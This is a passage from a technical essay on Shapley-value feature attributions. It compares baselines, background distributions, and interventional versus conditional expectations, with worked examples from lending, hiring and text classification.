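The rows give different values for lifting alone. If sex is drawn uniformly, the applicant is male half the time, so v(lifting) is 0.5. If sex is drawn from the data, the applicant is male 90 per cent of the time, so v(lifting) is 0.9. If the draw is conditioned on good lifting, v(lifting) is 1, because everyone in the data who lifts well is male.

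With two features, drawing absent features jointly rather than separately changes only v(∅), because that is the only case where more than one feature is absent. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two features are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. The average output is 0.5 under joint draws and 0.25 under separate draws. The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), so the two attributions sum to 0.5 under joint draws and 0.75 under separate draws.

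### What Shapley's theorem leaves open

Every row of the table satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the dummy property and additivity, yet the largest credit to sex is more than ten times the smallest. The credits can differ this much because each row is the Shapley value of a different game. Shapley's theorem identifies one fair division for a given v, but gives no reason to prefer one v to another.

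Sundararajan and Najmi used this point to challenge papers that justify an attribution method by citing the theorem. They called the uniqueness result "meaningless" in this setting in their preprint, and "inapplicable" in the published abstract. "Inapplicable" is fairer, since the theorem still holds for every game in the table.

Researchers have kept adding ways to remove features. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) lists 15 methods that use Shapley's weights and, between them, remove features in nine different ways.

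Lundberg and Lee stated their uniqueness theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given rule for turning a coalition into an input. Sundararajan and Najmi found a separate error in the theorem, the claim that its conditions make the symmetry axiom redundant. Suppose a model multiplies three features that are all 1 in the explained input and almost always 0 in the population. Adding the features in one fixed order gives nearly all the credit to the last, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third. The fixed-order method satisfies all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, so the theorem also needs the symmetry axiom.

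### Axioms about the game and axioms about the model

People who want an explanation care about the model, and the game is only a means of explaining it. Below are three of the game axioms beside Sundararajan and Najmi's versions for the model. Gevaert and Saeys call this kind of condition on the model a "functional axiom".

| Axiom | Condition on the game v | Condition on the model f |
|---|---|---|
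| Dummy | A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0 | A feature whose value never changes the output gets 0 |
| Symmetry | Two players who add the same to every coalition get the same | Two features that f treats alike get the same if their values match in the input and in the baseline |
| Linearity | Payoffs for a sum of games are sums of payoffs | Attributions for a sum of models are sums of attributions |

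Shapley values always satisfy the conditions on v, but whether they satisfy the conditions on f depends on how v represents the model. With a baseline, they satisfy all of them. For example, replacing an unused feature's value with its baseline value never changes the output, so the feature's marginal contributions are all 0. They remain 0 when averaged over a background. With the conditional expectation, however, an unused feature can receive credit for the information it carries about the others.

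Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional expectations violate linearity, but their example changes which features are players. They treat the models y² and x as having one feature each. For one input, y receives 22.5 from the first model and nothing from the second, but 13.25 from their sum. If both features are players in all three games, y receives 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. Linearity therefore holds as long as the set of features stays the same. The example does show that leaving an unused feature out of the game can change the other attributions.

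### A uniqueness theorem for baselines

Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley value of the baseline game Baseline Shapley. They prove that, for a fixed baseline x′ and apart from some technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies five axioms about the model and whose attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Three of the axioms are dummy, symmetry and linearity. The fourth, affine scale invariance, means that changing a feature's units or zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions unchanged. The fifth, demand monotonicity, means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value cannot reduce its attribution.

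The proof reduces attribution to cost sharing, where people's demands determine a total bill. Friedman and Moulin had published a uniqueness result for such problems in 1999. Scale invariance lets the proof move the baseline to zero and reverse the sign of any feature that is then negative. Adding a steep enough linear function to the model produces a function that increases in every feature, so the model equals this function minus the linear one. Linearity allows separate attributions for the two functions, each of which is a cost-sharing problem.

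Demand monotonicity is essential here because other methods satisfy the remaining conditions. One is Integrated Gradients, which moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), the prediction is 216. Baseline Shapley attributes 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, while Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36, in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the feature values. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a similar list of axioms, with a proportionality condition in place of demand monotonicity.

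Sundararajan and Najmi concede that the proportional result looks somewhat more principled in this example. Integrated Gradients also avoids inputs in which some features are set fully to the baseline and others are unchanged, such as a photograph with scattered black pixels. But it needs a model with gradients, so it can't be used on ensembles of decision trees. Both theorems assume the baseline has already been chosen.

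### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline stands out, one can compute Baseline Shapley attributions against many and average them. Merrick and Taly prove that this gives the Shapley value of the background game:

φ(v_D) = E[φ(v_R)], with R drawn from the background D.

Here v_D is the game with background D, and v_R is the game with R as its only baseline. The value of each coalition in v_D is the average of its values in the single-baseline games. Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so averaging before or after applying the Shapley formula gives the same result.

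The job applicant provides a check. We can compare him in turn with each kind of person in the data.

| Baseline person | Share of applicants | Credit to sex | Credit to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who doesn't lift well | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Man who doesn't lift well | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Man who lifts well | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The bottom row matches the attributions for joint draws in the earlier table. Sex receives half the credit when this man is compared with a woman who doesn't lift well, but little overall because only one applicant in ten is a woman.

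A feature's average attribution can be small even when its attributions against individual baselines are large. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that customers would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. The hour of the day had the largest attribution, ignoring sign, against more than 60 per cent of the individual baselines, but its average attribution was only 3 rentals because the positive and negative values largely cancelled out.

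The individual attributions can also be used to estimate the uncertainty of their average. With 100 randomly chosen baselines, the estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. At the time, the official Kernel SHAP software displayed a warning when users supplied more than 100 baselines.

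### Choosing what to compare with

Cognitive psychologists have found that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. Merrick and Taly draw on this research to argue that an attribution likewise explains why one outcome occurred rather than another, and that the background supplies the outcome used for comparison. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare that essay with essays that received an A−, rather than with every essay.

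The woman in the education and income example has a prediction of 2. Against the whole population, whose average prediction is 0, her income receives +2. Against people who share her education level, whose average income is 0.8 and average prediction 1.6, it receives +0.4. Against a group of successful loan applicants with an average income of 1.5, it receives −1. Education receives 0 each time, because the model doesn't use it. Each attribution is correct for its own comparison, and income's is negative only against the successful applicants because her score is below their average.

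Using people with her education as the background differs from using the conditional expectation, because the background stays the same for every coalition, including the empty one, while a conditional expectation uses a different group for each coalition. This is why Merrick and Taly cannot express a conditional expectation as an average over baselines from one background.

They also tried two backgrounds on a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American lending company. The model gave a high-income applicant a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection.

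| | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both columns, but someone who saw only the comparison with all applications would conclude that credit score, income and debt played no part in the rejection. An applicant who wants to know what separated them from successful borrowers needs the comparison with accepted applications.

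A poorly chosen background can produce a misleading explanation. Merrick and Taly examined a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave one person a low probability. With a uniform background, the average prediction was 0.82, and capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, almost all of the difference between that average and the person's prediction. Yet this person had no capital gains, and neither did over 90 per cent of the people in the data. Uniform draws almost never produce a value of exactly zero, so the explanation compared this person with people who had capital gains, who are rare in the data. With the data as background, capital gains received −0.03.

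Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline to suit the person who will read the explanation. A refused applicant cannot change their age, so the baseline could have the same age, and age would then receive no credit. But whoever chooses the baseline can also use it to keep a feature out of the explanation. A lender that used a baseline with the applicant's own sex would report an attribution of 0 for sex even if the model discriminated by sex.

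### Should equal values earn equal credit?

The background can also produce different attributions for two features that have the same value and play the same role in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi take the model f = X₁ + X₂, with independent features that each equal 1 or 2. X₁ equals 2 with probability p, and X₂ with probability q. The average of X₁ is 1 + p, so for the input (2, 2) the first feature receives 2 − (1 + p) = 1 − p, and the second likewise receives 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry that could mislead readers about the model.

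Janzing and colleagues reply that the unequal split makes sense because the attributions explain why the output differs from its average, and a value further from its own average contributes more to that difference. They argue that if x₁ were exactly average, we would certainly say it contributed nothing. They add that the game is not symmetric, because knowing the first feature changes the expected output by a different amount from knowing the second.

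Janzing and colleagues are right about what this attribution measures. In the example, a 2 is ordinary for the first feature and rare for the second. Someone who wants to know whether the model uses the two features in the same way can use a baseline such as (1, 1), which gives each feature an attribution of 1. Both sides agree on the mathematics. Sundararajan and Najmi themselves note that symmetry carries over to an averaged baseline if the background is symmetric in the two features.

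### What the game discards

However carefully someone chooses the background, the game keeps only one number for each coalition. With two features it contains four numbers, while the model may have a different output for every point on a plane. The product model of Kumar and colleagues, which gave every feature the same credit, is an extreme case. If the features are independent, the value of a coalition is

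v(S) = (product of the present values) × (product of the absent features' means).

When every feature has mean 0, only the full coalition has a nonzero value, so each of the d features receives f(x)/d. The features here are uncorrelated, so the interventional and conditional expectations give the same attributions.

The equal split depends on the means. In the earlier example, features at 10 and 0.1 received 0.5 each. If both means are 1 instead of 0, the four coalition values are 1 for the empty coalition, 10 for the first feature, 0.1 for the second and 1 for both. The attributions become +4.95 and −4.95. The model and the input are the same, but the coalition values now reflect that the first feature is far above its mean and the second is below its mean.

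### Missing words

The way to make a word absent depends on the text model. Older models often take a count of each word as input, so an absent word has a count of 0. Language models take a sequence of words as input. Deleting a word from the sequence shortens the sentence and may make it ungrammatical. Masking replaces the word with a placeholder, much like a baseline. One can also replace it with a random word, as with a background distribution, or with a word that fits the remaining text, as with a conditional expectation.

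*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) shows how much the choice of replacement words can change a word's measured contribution. A BERT language model trained to classify film reviews labelled "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure the contribution of "plot", Lu kept "is fun but" and filled the other two positions with words that fitted the context. The model gave "practice is fun but brief" a 0.51 probability of being negative. Restoring "plot" reduced this to 0.03, so the word appeared to make the review much more positive. With "script is fun but vague", restoring "plot" reduced the probability only from 0.82 to 0.71. Lu's reference ranking, however, places "plot" second among the words that push the review towards a negative label. That ranking is a weak standard, since Lu chose it by testing candidates proposed by language researchers, but the large difference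 between the two results doesn't depend on it. Lu recommends replacements that reveal nothing about the label, and gives more weight to those that leave the model uncertain. A mask doesn't automatically meet this requirement, because it is still an input and the model's response to it depends on how it was used in training.

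## Interventional expectations: breaking the link between features

The interventional expectation fills in a missing income by borrowing one from somebody else, whoever that happens to be. With the whole population as background, the value of a coalition is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)].

The values of all the absent features come from the same randomly drawn person. The software estimates this expectation from a sample of people. It overwrites the features in S in each person's record with the values from the person being explained, runs the model on the modified records and averages the outputs.

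Suppose the woman has education 1 and income 1, and the sample has three people with incomes of −1.2, 0.1 and 1.4. To calculate the value of the coalition containing only education, the software gives all three people her education and leaves their incomes as they are. The model, 2 × income, returns −2.4, 0.2 and 2.8, which average 0.2. With a larger sample, the average would approach 0, the value for the whole population.

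### Linear models

A linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_dx_d has a simple answer. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, however the features depend on one another, so

v(S) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ (over features in S) + Σ βⱼE[Xⱼ] (over the rest).

When feature i joins S, the term βᵢE[Xᵢ] becomes βᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is therefore βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) for every coalition. The Shapley weights add up to 1, so averaging leaves this number as it is:

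φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]).

Aas and colleagues gave this formula for independent features, but with the interventional expectation it also holds for dependent ones. In the running example, education receives 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 and income receives 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. These attributions would be the same if the correlation were 0 or 0.99 instead of 0.8.

Dependence can still affect the attributions when features interact. Suppose the model multiplies education by income. Its average output is 0.8, because the average product of two standardised features is their correlation. A coalition of either feature alone has a value of 0, since the other feature averages 0. The coalition of both has a value of 1 × 1 = 1. Each feature therefore receives ½(0 − 0.8) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.1. If the features were independent, the average output would be 0 and each would receive 0.5. The interventional expectation breaks only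 the link between present and absent features. The empty coalition has no present features, so its value still reflects the correlation.

### Why an unused feature receives nothing

Suppose f ignores feature i, and S is any coalition without i. To calculate v(S), we draw a person and take all the absent features from them, including i. To calculate v(S ∪ {i}), we can draw the same person but replace their value of i with xᵢ. The two hybrid inputs differ only in a feature that the model ignores, so the outputs are equal. This is true of every person we might draw, so the averages v(S) and v(S ∪ {i}) are equal. Feature i therefore has a marginal contribution of 0 to every coalition, which makes its attribution 0.

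The proof works because both averages are taken over the same people. A conditional expectation would average over different people once feature i was known, which is why education could receive 0.8 points in the running example.

Interventional attributions always give 0 to a feature that the model never reads. This matters to a lender that must tell a refused applicant which factors counted against them, since it would not want to name one that its model ignores. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023), written at the American company Discover Financial Services, describes interventional attributions as "true to the model" and better suited to explaining a specific model. A feature that the model does use can also receive 0 when its effects cancel, so a 0 does not prove that the model ignores the feature.

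### Setting an input as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional expectation is the right quantity in principle, regardless of its convenience. They start from a standard problem in causal inference. Suppose a hidden cause affects X₁, X₂ and X₃, and these three variables all affect an outcome Y. People with a high X₁ will also tend to have unusual values of X₂ and X₃, so their average Y reflects the influence of all three variables.

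To isolate the influence of X₁, we can imagine setting it to x₁ for everybody and leaving X₂ and X₃ alone. Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(X₁ = x₁). In this example, E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] is the average of E[Y | x₁, X₂, X₃] over the joint distribution of X₂ and X₃ in the whole population, not just among people who have X₁ = x₁. The intervention does not change X₂ or X₃, so the link between them remains.

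Janzing and colleagues then separate a feature in the world from the value that someone feeds to the model. A woman has an education, and a loan application has a field for education. Normally the field records the fact, but a clerk could type a different number without changing her schooling or her income. The values in the fields cause the model's output, whatever the causal relations among schooling, income and anything else outside the computer. Setting the fields in S to x_S is therefore an intervention on the causes of the output. The other fields keep their usual joint distribution, which gives

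E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)].

The right-hand side is the interventional expectation. Y is the model's output, such as a credit score, not the outcome the score predicts, such as whether the borrower repays. Janzing and colleagues therefore don't have to take a position on whether education raises income. They acknowledge that an earlier paper by Datta and colleagues already contained the ideas, at least implicitly.

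It is easy to confuse a model's output with the outcome it predicts. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) adopts the interventional version and repeats its causal reading, with the features as common causes of "an outcome Y". This is true by construction if Y is the model's output, but if Y is repayment, the claim would need evidence that the features cause it.

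The argument is mathematically sound, and it shows that the interventional expectation measures the effect of changing a model's inputs. It does not by itself establish that an attribution ought to measure this. Someone could accept every step and still want to know what can be inferred about a person's likely score from her education, which is a question about information rather than intervention. Sarpong and Commey regard the interventional version as the natural one for debugging a model or discovering its mechanism. The argument is most convincing for debugging, where the aim is to find out which inputs the model responds to.

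### Two identical features

Janzing and colleagues illustrate their objection to conditional expectations with two binary features that are always equal. Each pair of values, (0, 0) and (1, 1), has probability one half. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. For the input (1, 1), the two expectations give these games.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
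| First feature only | 1 | 1 |
| Second feature only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to the first | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Attribution to the second | 0.25 | 0 |

The two games differ only in the value of the coalition containing just the second feature. Under the conditional expectation, knowing that the second feature is 1 reveals that the first is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Under the interventional expectation, the first feature is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The conditional attribution to the second feature is x₁/2 − 1/4, which is nonzero for either input. Janzing and colleagues conclude that under the conditional expectation, a nonzero attribution does not imply that the model depends on the feature.

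Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the interventional one only as an approximation. Kumar and colleagues find the same mismatch in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was conceptually right, and that researchers who tried to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately were moving it away from the correct answer. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, use the interventional expectation by default.

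### Experiments with linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two expectations numerically. They used linear models, f(x) = α₀ + Σ αⱼxⱼ, and took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the true attribution of feature j. They measured each method's error as the difference between its attribution and this value. They computed interventional attributions with the SHAP package and conditional ones with shapr, which implements the methods of Aas and colleagues.

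In the first experiment, the data had three Gaussian features with a random covariance matrix. One coefficient was 0, and the others were random. The second experiment had ten features, three of them with coefficients of 0. Both experiments had 1,000 runs, each with a new model and a new input. The third experiment used 10,299 smartphone records of people's movements. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four of the 561 features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained its output for a random record.

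They concluded from the errors that the interventional expectation was the better choice. Its results were most precise for features with coefficients of 0, as expected from the zero-credit proof.

However, the benchmark αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) is itself the interventional attribution for a linear model, as derived above, so the interventional method could differ from it only through sampling error. The conditional method would differ from it even with perfect knowledge of the data. In the running example, the conditional attributions of 0.8 for education and 1.2 for income would count as errors of +0.8 and −0.8. If the experiment had instead taken 0.8 and 1.2 as the true values, the interventional method would have had errors of the same size.

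Janzing and colleagues justify using the terms αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the standard by noting that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, but the attributions 0.8 and 1.2 also add up to that difference. Crediting each term entirely to the feature that appears in it assumes that a feature should get no credit for the information it carries about the others, which is the point in dispute. The experiments show that the two methods can disagree noticeably on real data, although in the activity experiment part of the disagreement may come from errors in estimating the conditional expectation.

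### Inputs that never occur

The interventional expectation has a drawback that is not visible in linear models. Its hybrid inputs combine one person's values with another's, and some of these combinations are rare or impossible. In the running example, the value of education alone is calculated by pairing an education of 1 with incomes from the whole population, of which 16 per cent are below −1. Among people whose education is 1, incomes have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so only about 1 in 740 is below −1. The interventional average therefore gives the combination of an education of 1 and an income below −1 more than a hundred times its actual weight among these people.

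This does no harm here, because the model is 2 × income everywhere. A model learned from data is less predictable where it had no training data. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset with two standard Gaussian features, X₁ and X₂, and a third defined as their product, X₃ = X₁X₂. To value the coalition of the first two features, the software keeps x₁ and x₂ and draws X₃ from other rows of the data. Almost every resulting input breaks the equation X₃ = X₁X₂, which held for all the training data.

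The consequences can be large even with simple models. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent with mean zero, X₃ always equals X₁ × X₂, and we want to explain the input (1, 2, 2). If one model outputs x₃ and another outputs x₁ × x₂, they agree on every input that can occur, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Yet the interventional attributions are (0, 0, 2) for the first model and (1, 1, 0) for the second. A defender can reply that the models use different features and that the attributions correctly reflect this difference. That would help an engineer who wanted to know which columns could be deleted. It would help much less if the question was what the model had learned about the population, because the data didn't favor either formula.

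Drawing each absent feature separately makes off-distribution inputs even more common. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley explanations in high-stakes settings, reports that analysts rated this version the clearest, so explanations that readers find clear can still rely on such inputs. Kumar and colleagues warn that off-distribution inputs also leave attributions open to deliberate manipulation.

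### How flexible models extrapolate

The best-known evidence about off-distribution inputs concerns an older method, permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the rows of the data and measures how much the model's error rises. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) point out in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that if a model uses both pregnancy and gender, shuffling pregnancy means asking the model for predictions about pregnant men.

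Hooker and colleagues tested permutation importance on simulated data with a known answer. Each of the ten features was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, with weights of 1 for the first five and 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for the rest. The features were independent except for the first two, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. In each of 50 simulations with 2,000 observations, they trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression, then ranked the features by permutation importance.

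When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in line with their true weights. At a correlation of 0.9, the two flexible models, the forest and the network, ranked the first two features above the other three with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear regression still ranked them correctly. Hooker and colleagues explain this with a theorem that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's expected permutation importance depends only on its squared coefficient and its spread, regardless of its correlations.

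The exaggeration also depended on sample size. In a further test, the first two features had weights of 0.8, and the samples ranged from 100 to 5,000 observations. More data removed the exaggeration when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

A simpler simulation with two features shows what goes wrong. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The 200 training points lay near the diagonal of a square, with almost none in the corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. A decision tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each. A rectangle that covers the empty corner has to extend far enough to include some training points. The tree predicts a high outcome there if the rectangle extends to points where both features are high, and a low outcome if it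 extends to points where both are low. Averaged over a hundred forests, the prediction in that corner depended on x₂ as well as x₁, so shuffling x₂ raised the error.

Neural networks went wrong differently, with random fluctuations far from the training points making features look important. A hundred networks trained on data of this kind differed from one another much more there than near the training points.

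### From permutation importance to Shapley values

Permutation importance is a global measure of accuracy, whereas a local Shapley attribution divides a single prediction among the features. Hooker and colleagues mention Shapley values only briefly, saying that some implementations have the same structure as permutation importance and can mislead in the same way. Their simulations do not measure how much these implementations mislead.

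The Shapley formula suggests that the problem is hard to avoid. Take two closely related features, 1 and 2. Each marginal contribution of feature 1 compares a coalition S with S ∪ {1}. If S contains feature 2, then S has feature 2 without feature 1; otherwise, S ∪ {1} has feature 1 without feature 2. Every marginal contribution therefore uses one coalition that separates the pair, and the interventional expectation fills in the absent feature with mismatched values.

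In the forest example, suppose both features are 0.9. The first feature alone should be worth about 0.9, because the outcome depends on nothing else. But the interventional expectation pairs x₁ = 0.9 with low values of x₂, for which some trees predict low outcomes. This lowers the value of the first feature alone and shifts part of its credit to the second, which had no influence on the outcome in the data.

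Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, likewise argue that SHAP extrapolates, and reuse the simulation with ten features. They knew of no earlier systematic study of how strongly the problem affects SHAP. *shapr* (2025), a paper on the package of that name, goes further and says that the interventional version is known to give misleading conclusions when features are highly dependent. But whether a conclusion is misleading depends on what the reader thought the attribution described.

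### Auditing a model or learning about the world

Hooker and colleagues distinguish a "model audit" from statistical inference. An audit summarises the behaviour of a fixed, fitted model. Inference treats the model as an estimate of some true relationship, so any importance calculated from it is also an estimate. They are interested in inference, and their claim of bias is about the gap between the fitted forest and the true weights.

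An auditor can therefore answer much of the criticism. The forest's predictions depend on x₂ in the empty corners, even though the outcome does not. An attribution that gives x₂ some credit describes the forest correctly and would be wrong only as a description of the outcome. The corners also matter if unusual inputs might reach the model, through a typing error or because a lender starts serving a new population.

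This answer is less satisfactory for a local explanation. If no real applicant falls in the corner, the forest's behaviour there has never affected anyone's score. An applicant who reads that x₂ added 0.1 to her score would naturally assume that the figure is based on people like her. It may come largely from combinations of feature values that nobody has, and she can't tell from the attribution alone.

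One response is to generate only plausible hybrids. Borgonovo and colleagues predict a feature from all the others and shuffle only the residuals, the part the prediction misses. They convert every feature to a Gaussian scale before doing this and then convert it back, which keeps the new values within the observed range. They prove that the new inputs follow the same distribution as the real data if the dependence between features has a Gaussian form. Hooker and colleagues recommend sampling the feature's values conditional on the other features, retraining the model without the feature's information, or preferably both.

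In their simulations, these alternatives agreed with one another and no longer exaggerated the importance of the two correlated features. But they measure something different. For a linear model whose features depend on one another linearly, a feature's new importance is proportional to its squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. With two standardised features and a correlation of 0.8, that part is 0.36, so each feature would keep only 36 per cent of the importance it would have if the two were independent, even though the coefficients, and hence the model's response to each input, are the same in both cases.

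The choice can change practical decisions. An early version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* compared feature rankings for a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Shuffling temperature and reusing the forest made temperature look important, but shuffling it and training a new forest made it look quite unimportant. An analyst who kept only the top features might have kept temperature instead of the year feature, and made worse predictions as a result.

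Gnasso, who develops methods for the conditional version, says that the choice between the expectations is not settled and that they measure different quantities. He considers extrapolation a drawback when the question is which features carry information about the prediction, rather than what would happen if someone changed them. To avoid extrapolation, the analyst must model how the features depend on one another or retrain the original model. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for biased importance scores, notes that one conditional shuffling method works well with up to about 500 observations but becomes computationally intractable as the sample grows.

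## Conditional expectations: keeping the link between features

The conditional expectation fills in a missing income with the incomes of people who match the woman on everything already known about her. The value of a coalition is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Sundararajan and Najmi describe how to calculate the conditional expectation from a table of data by filtering. The procedure starts with every row and, each time a feature joins the coalition, removes the rows whose value for that feature differs from the explained input's. It then averages the model's outputs over the remaining rows. Because it never overwrites a value, it never creates a hybrid of the explained input and another row.

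For the hundred imaginary people in the earlier table, half of whom have high education, the model 2 × income has an average prediction of 0. Keeping only the 50 people with high education leaves 45 predictions of 2 and five of −2, which average 1.6. Keeping only those who also have high incomes leaves 45 people, all with a prediction of 2.

Aas and colleagues chose this definition because they wanted v(S) to resemble the estimate of f(x) that someone would make knowing only the features in S. Among all guesses based on those features, the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error. In the Gaussian version of the example, people whose education is 1 have predictions with mean 1.6 and variance 4 × 0.36 = 1.44, so guessing 1.6 for all of them gives an average squared error of 1.44. Guessing 0, the interventional value, gives 1.44 + 1.6² = 4. Under this definition, a feature's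 attribution is the average amount by which learning that feature changes the best guess.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional definition as standard, although recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional one by default.

### Two correlated features

For a linear model f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features are standardised Gaussians with correlation ρ, knowing one feature changes the expected value of the other from 0 to ρ times the known value. These expectations give the game's four values, one for each subset of the features.

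| Known features | Best guess of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First | β₁x₁ + β₂ρx₁ |
| Second | β₂x₂ + β₁ρx₂ |
| Both | β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ |

The first feature's attribution is half of what it adds alone plus half of what it adds to the second:

φ₁ = ½(β₁x₁ + β₂ρx₁) + ½(β₁x₁ − β₁ρx₂).

Collecting terms, and doing the same for the second feature, gives

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + ½ρ(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁).

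Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the same pair of formulas and finds their second terms difficult to interpret. The first terms, β₁x₁ and β₂x₂, are the interventional attributions, and the second terms can be read as transfers of credit between the features. The expected value of β₂x₂ given x₁ is β₂ρx₁, and half of that amount moves from the second feature to the first. Similarly, half of β₁ρx₂ moves from the first feature to the second. The transfers cancel when the attributions are added, so the total is unchanged.

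They can also cancel within a single attribution. If the model is education + income and both are 1, each feature receives 1 whatever the correlation. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) adds an interaction, a × education × income, and obtains 1 + ½a(1 − ρ) for each feature at the same input. The interventional attributions are identical, because both methods divide the same total between two interchangeable features. Conditional and interventional attributions can therefore agree for one person by coincidence, even though they generally differ when features are dependent.

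In the running example, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 2 and ρ = 0.8, so the formulas again give 0.8 for the woman's education and 1.2 for her income.

Now suppose her education is −1 and her income is still 1. Her prediction is still 2, so the gap to divide is also still 2. Education now receives −0.8 and income receives 2.8, which is more than the whole gap. If we learn her income first, the best guess rises from 0 to 2. If we learn her education first, the guess falls to −1.6, and learning her income then raises it by 3.6, to 2. Income receives the average of the two increases, 2 and 3.6, which is 2.8.

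This is a reasonable account of what we learn, since an income of 1 is more surprising in someone with little education, but it is an odd account of the model. A lender using these numbers would tell her that her education had lowered her score by 0.8 points, although her score would have been the same with any level of education.

Even a feature that the model uses can receive credit with an unexpected sign. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with three equally common inputs (x, y), namely (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model 100x + y. Raising y always raises the output, yet the attribution to y is about +16.1 for the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1). Because y is 0 only when x is 1, knowing that y is 0 raises the expected value of x, which has a hundred times the weight of y.

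### More than two features

With more features, the best guess of the missing ones has to combine several clues. If all the features are jointly Gaussian with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, a table of the variances and covariances, then

E[X_S̄ | X_S = x_S] = μ_S̄ + Σ_S̄S Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S).

The last bracket contains the differences between the known features and their means. Σ_S̄S contains the covariances between missing and known features, and Σ_SS those among the known features. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ_SS avoids double-counting information that the known features share. For example, suppose we know two standardised measures of schooling. Each has a correlation of 0.8 with income, and their correlation with each other is 0.9. If both measures are 1, adding their separate predictions would give an expected income of 1.6. The formula instead weights each measure by 0.8/1.9 = 0.42,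 so the expected income is 0.84, only slightly more than the 0.8 predicted from one measure alone.

For a linear model, v(S) is the output with the missing features set to their expected values given the features in S. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) shows that every attribution is then a weighted sum of all the features' deviations from their means, with weights that depend only on the coefficients and Σ. The attribution for income can therefore change when any feature correlated with income changes.

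In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues explain the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features of mean 0, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If only the last two features are correlated, the two-feature formula gives them 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which approach 2.5 each as ρ approaches 1. Correlation evens out the credit between features whose values agree, even though their coefficients are still 2 and 3.

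For a nonlinear model, calculating the conditional expectation generally requires the whole conditional distribution of the missing features, because the average output generally differs from the output at the average input. Aas and colleagues knew of no explicit formula for the attributions in the general case where features are dependent and the model is nonlinear.

### Judging a model where there are data

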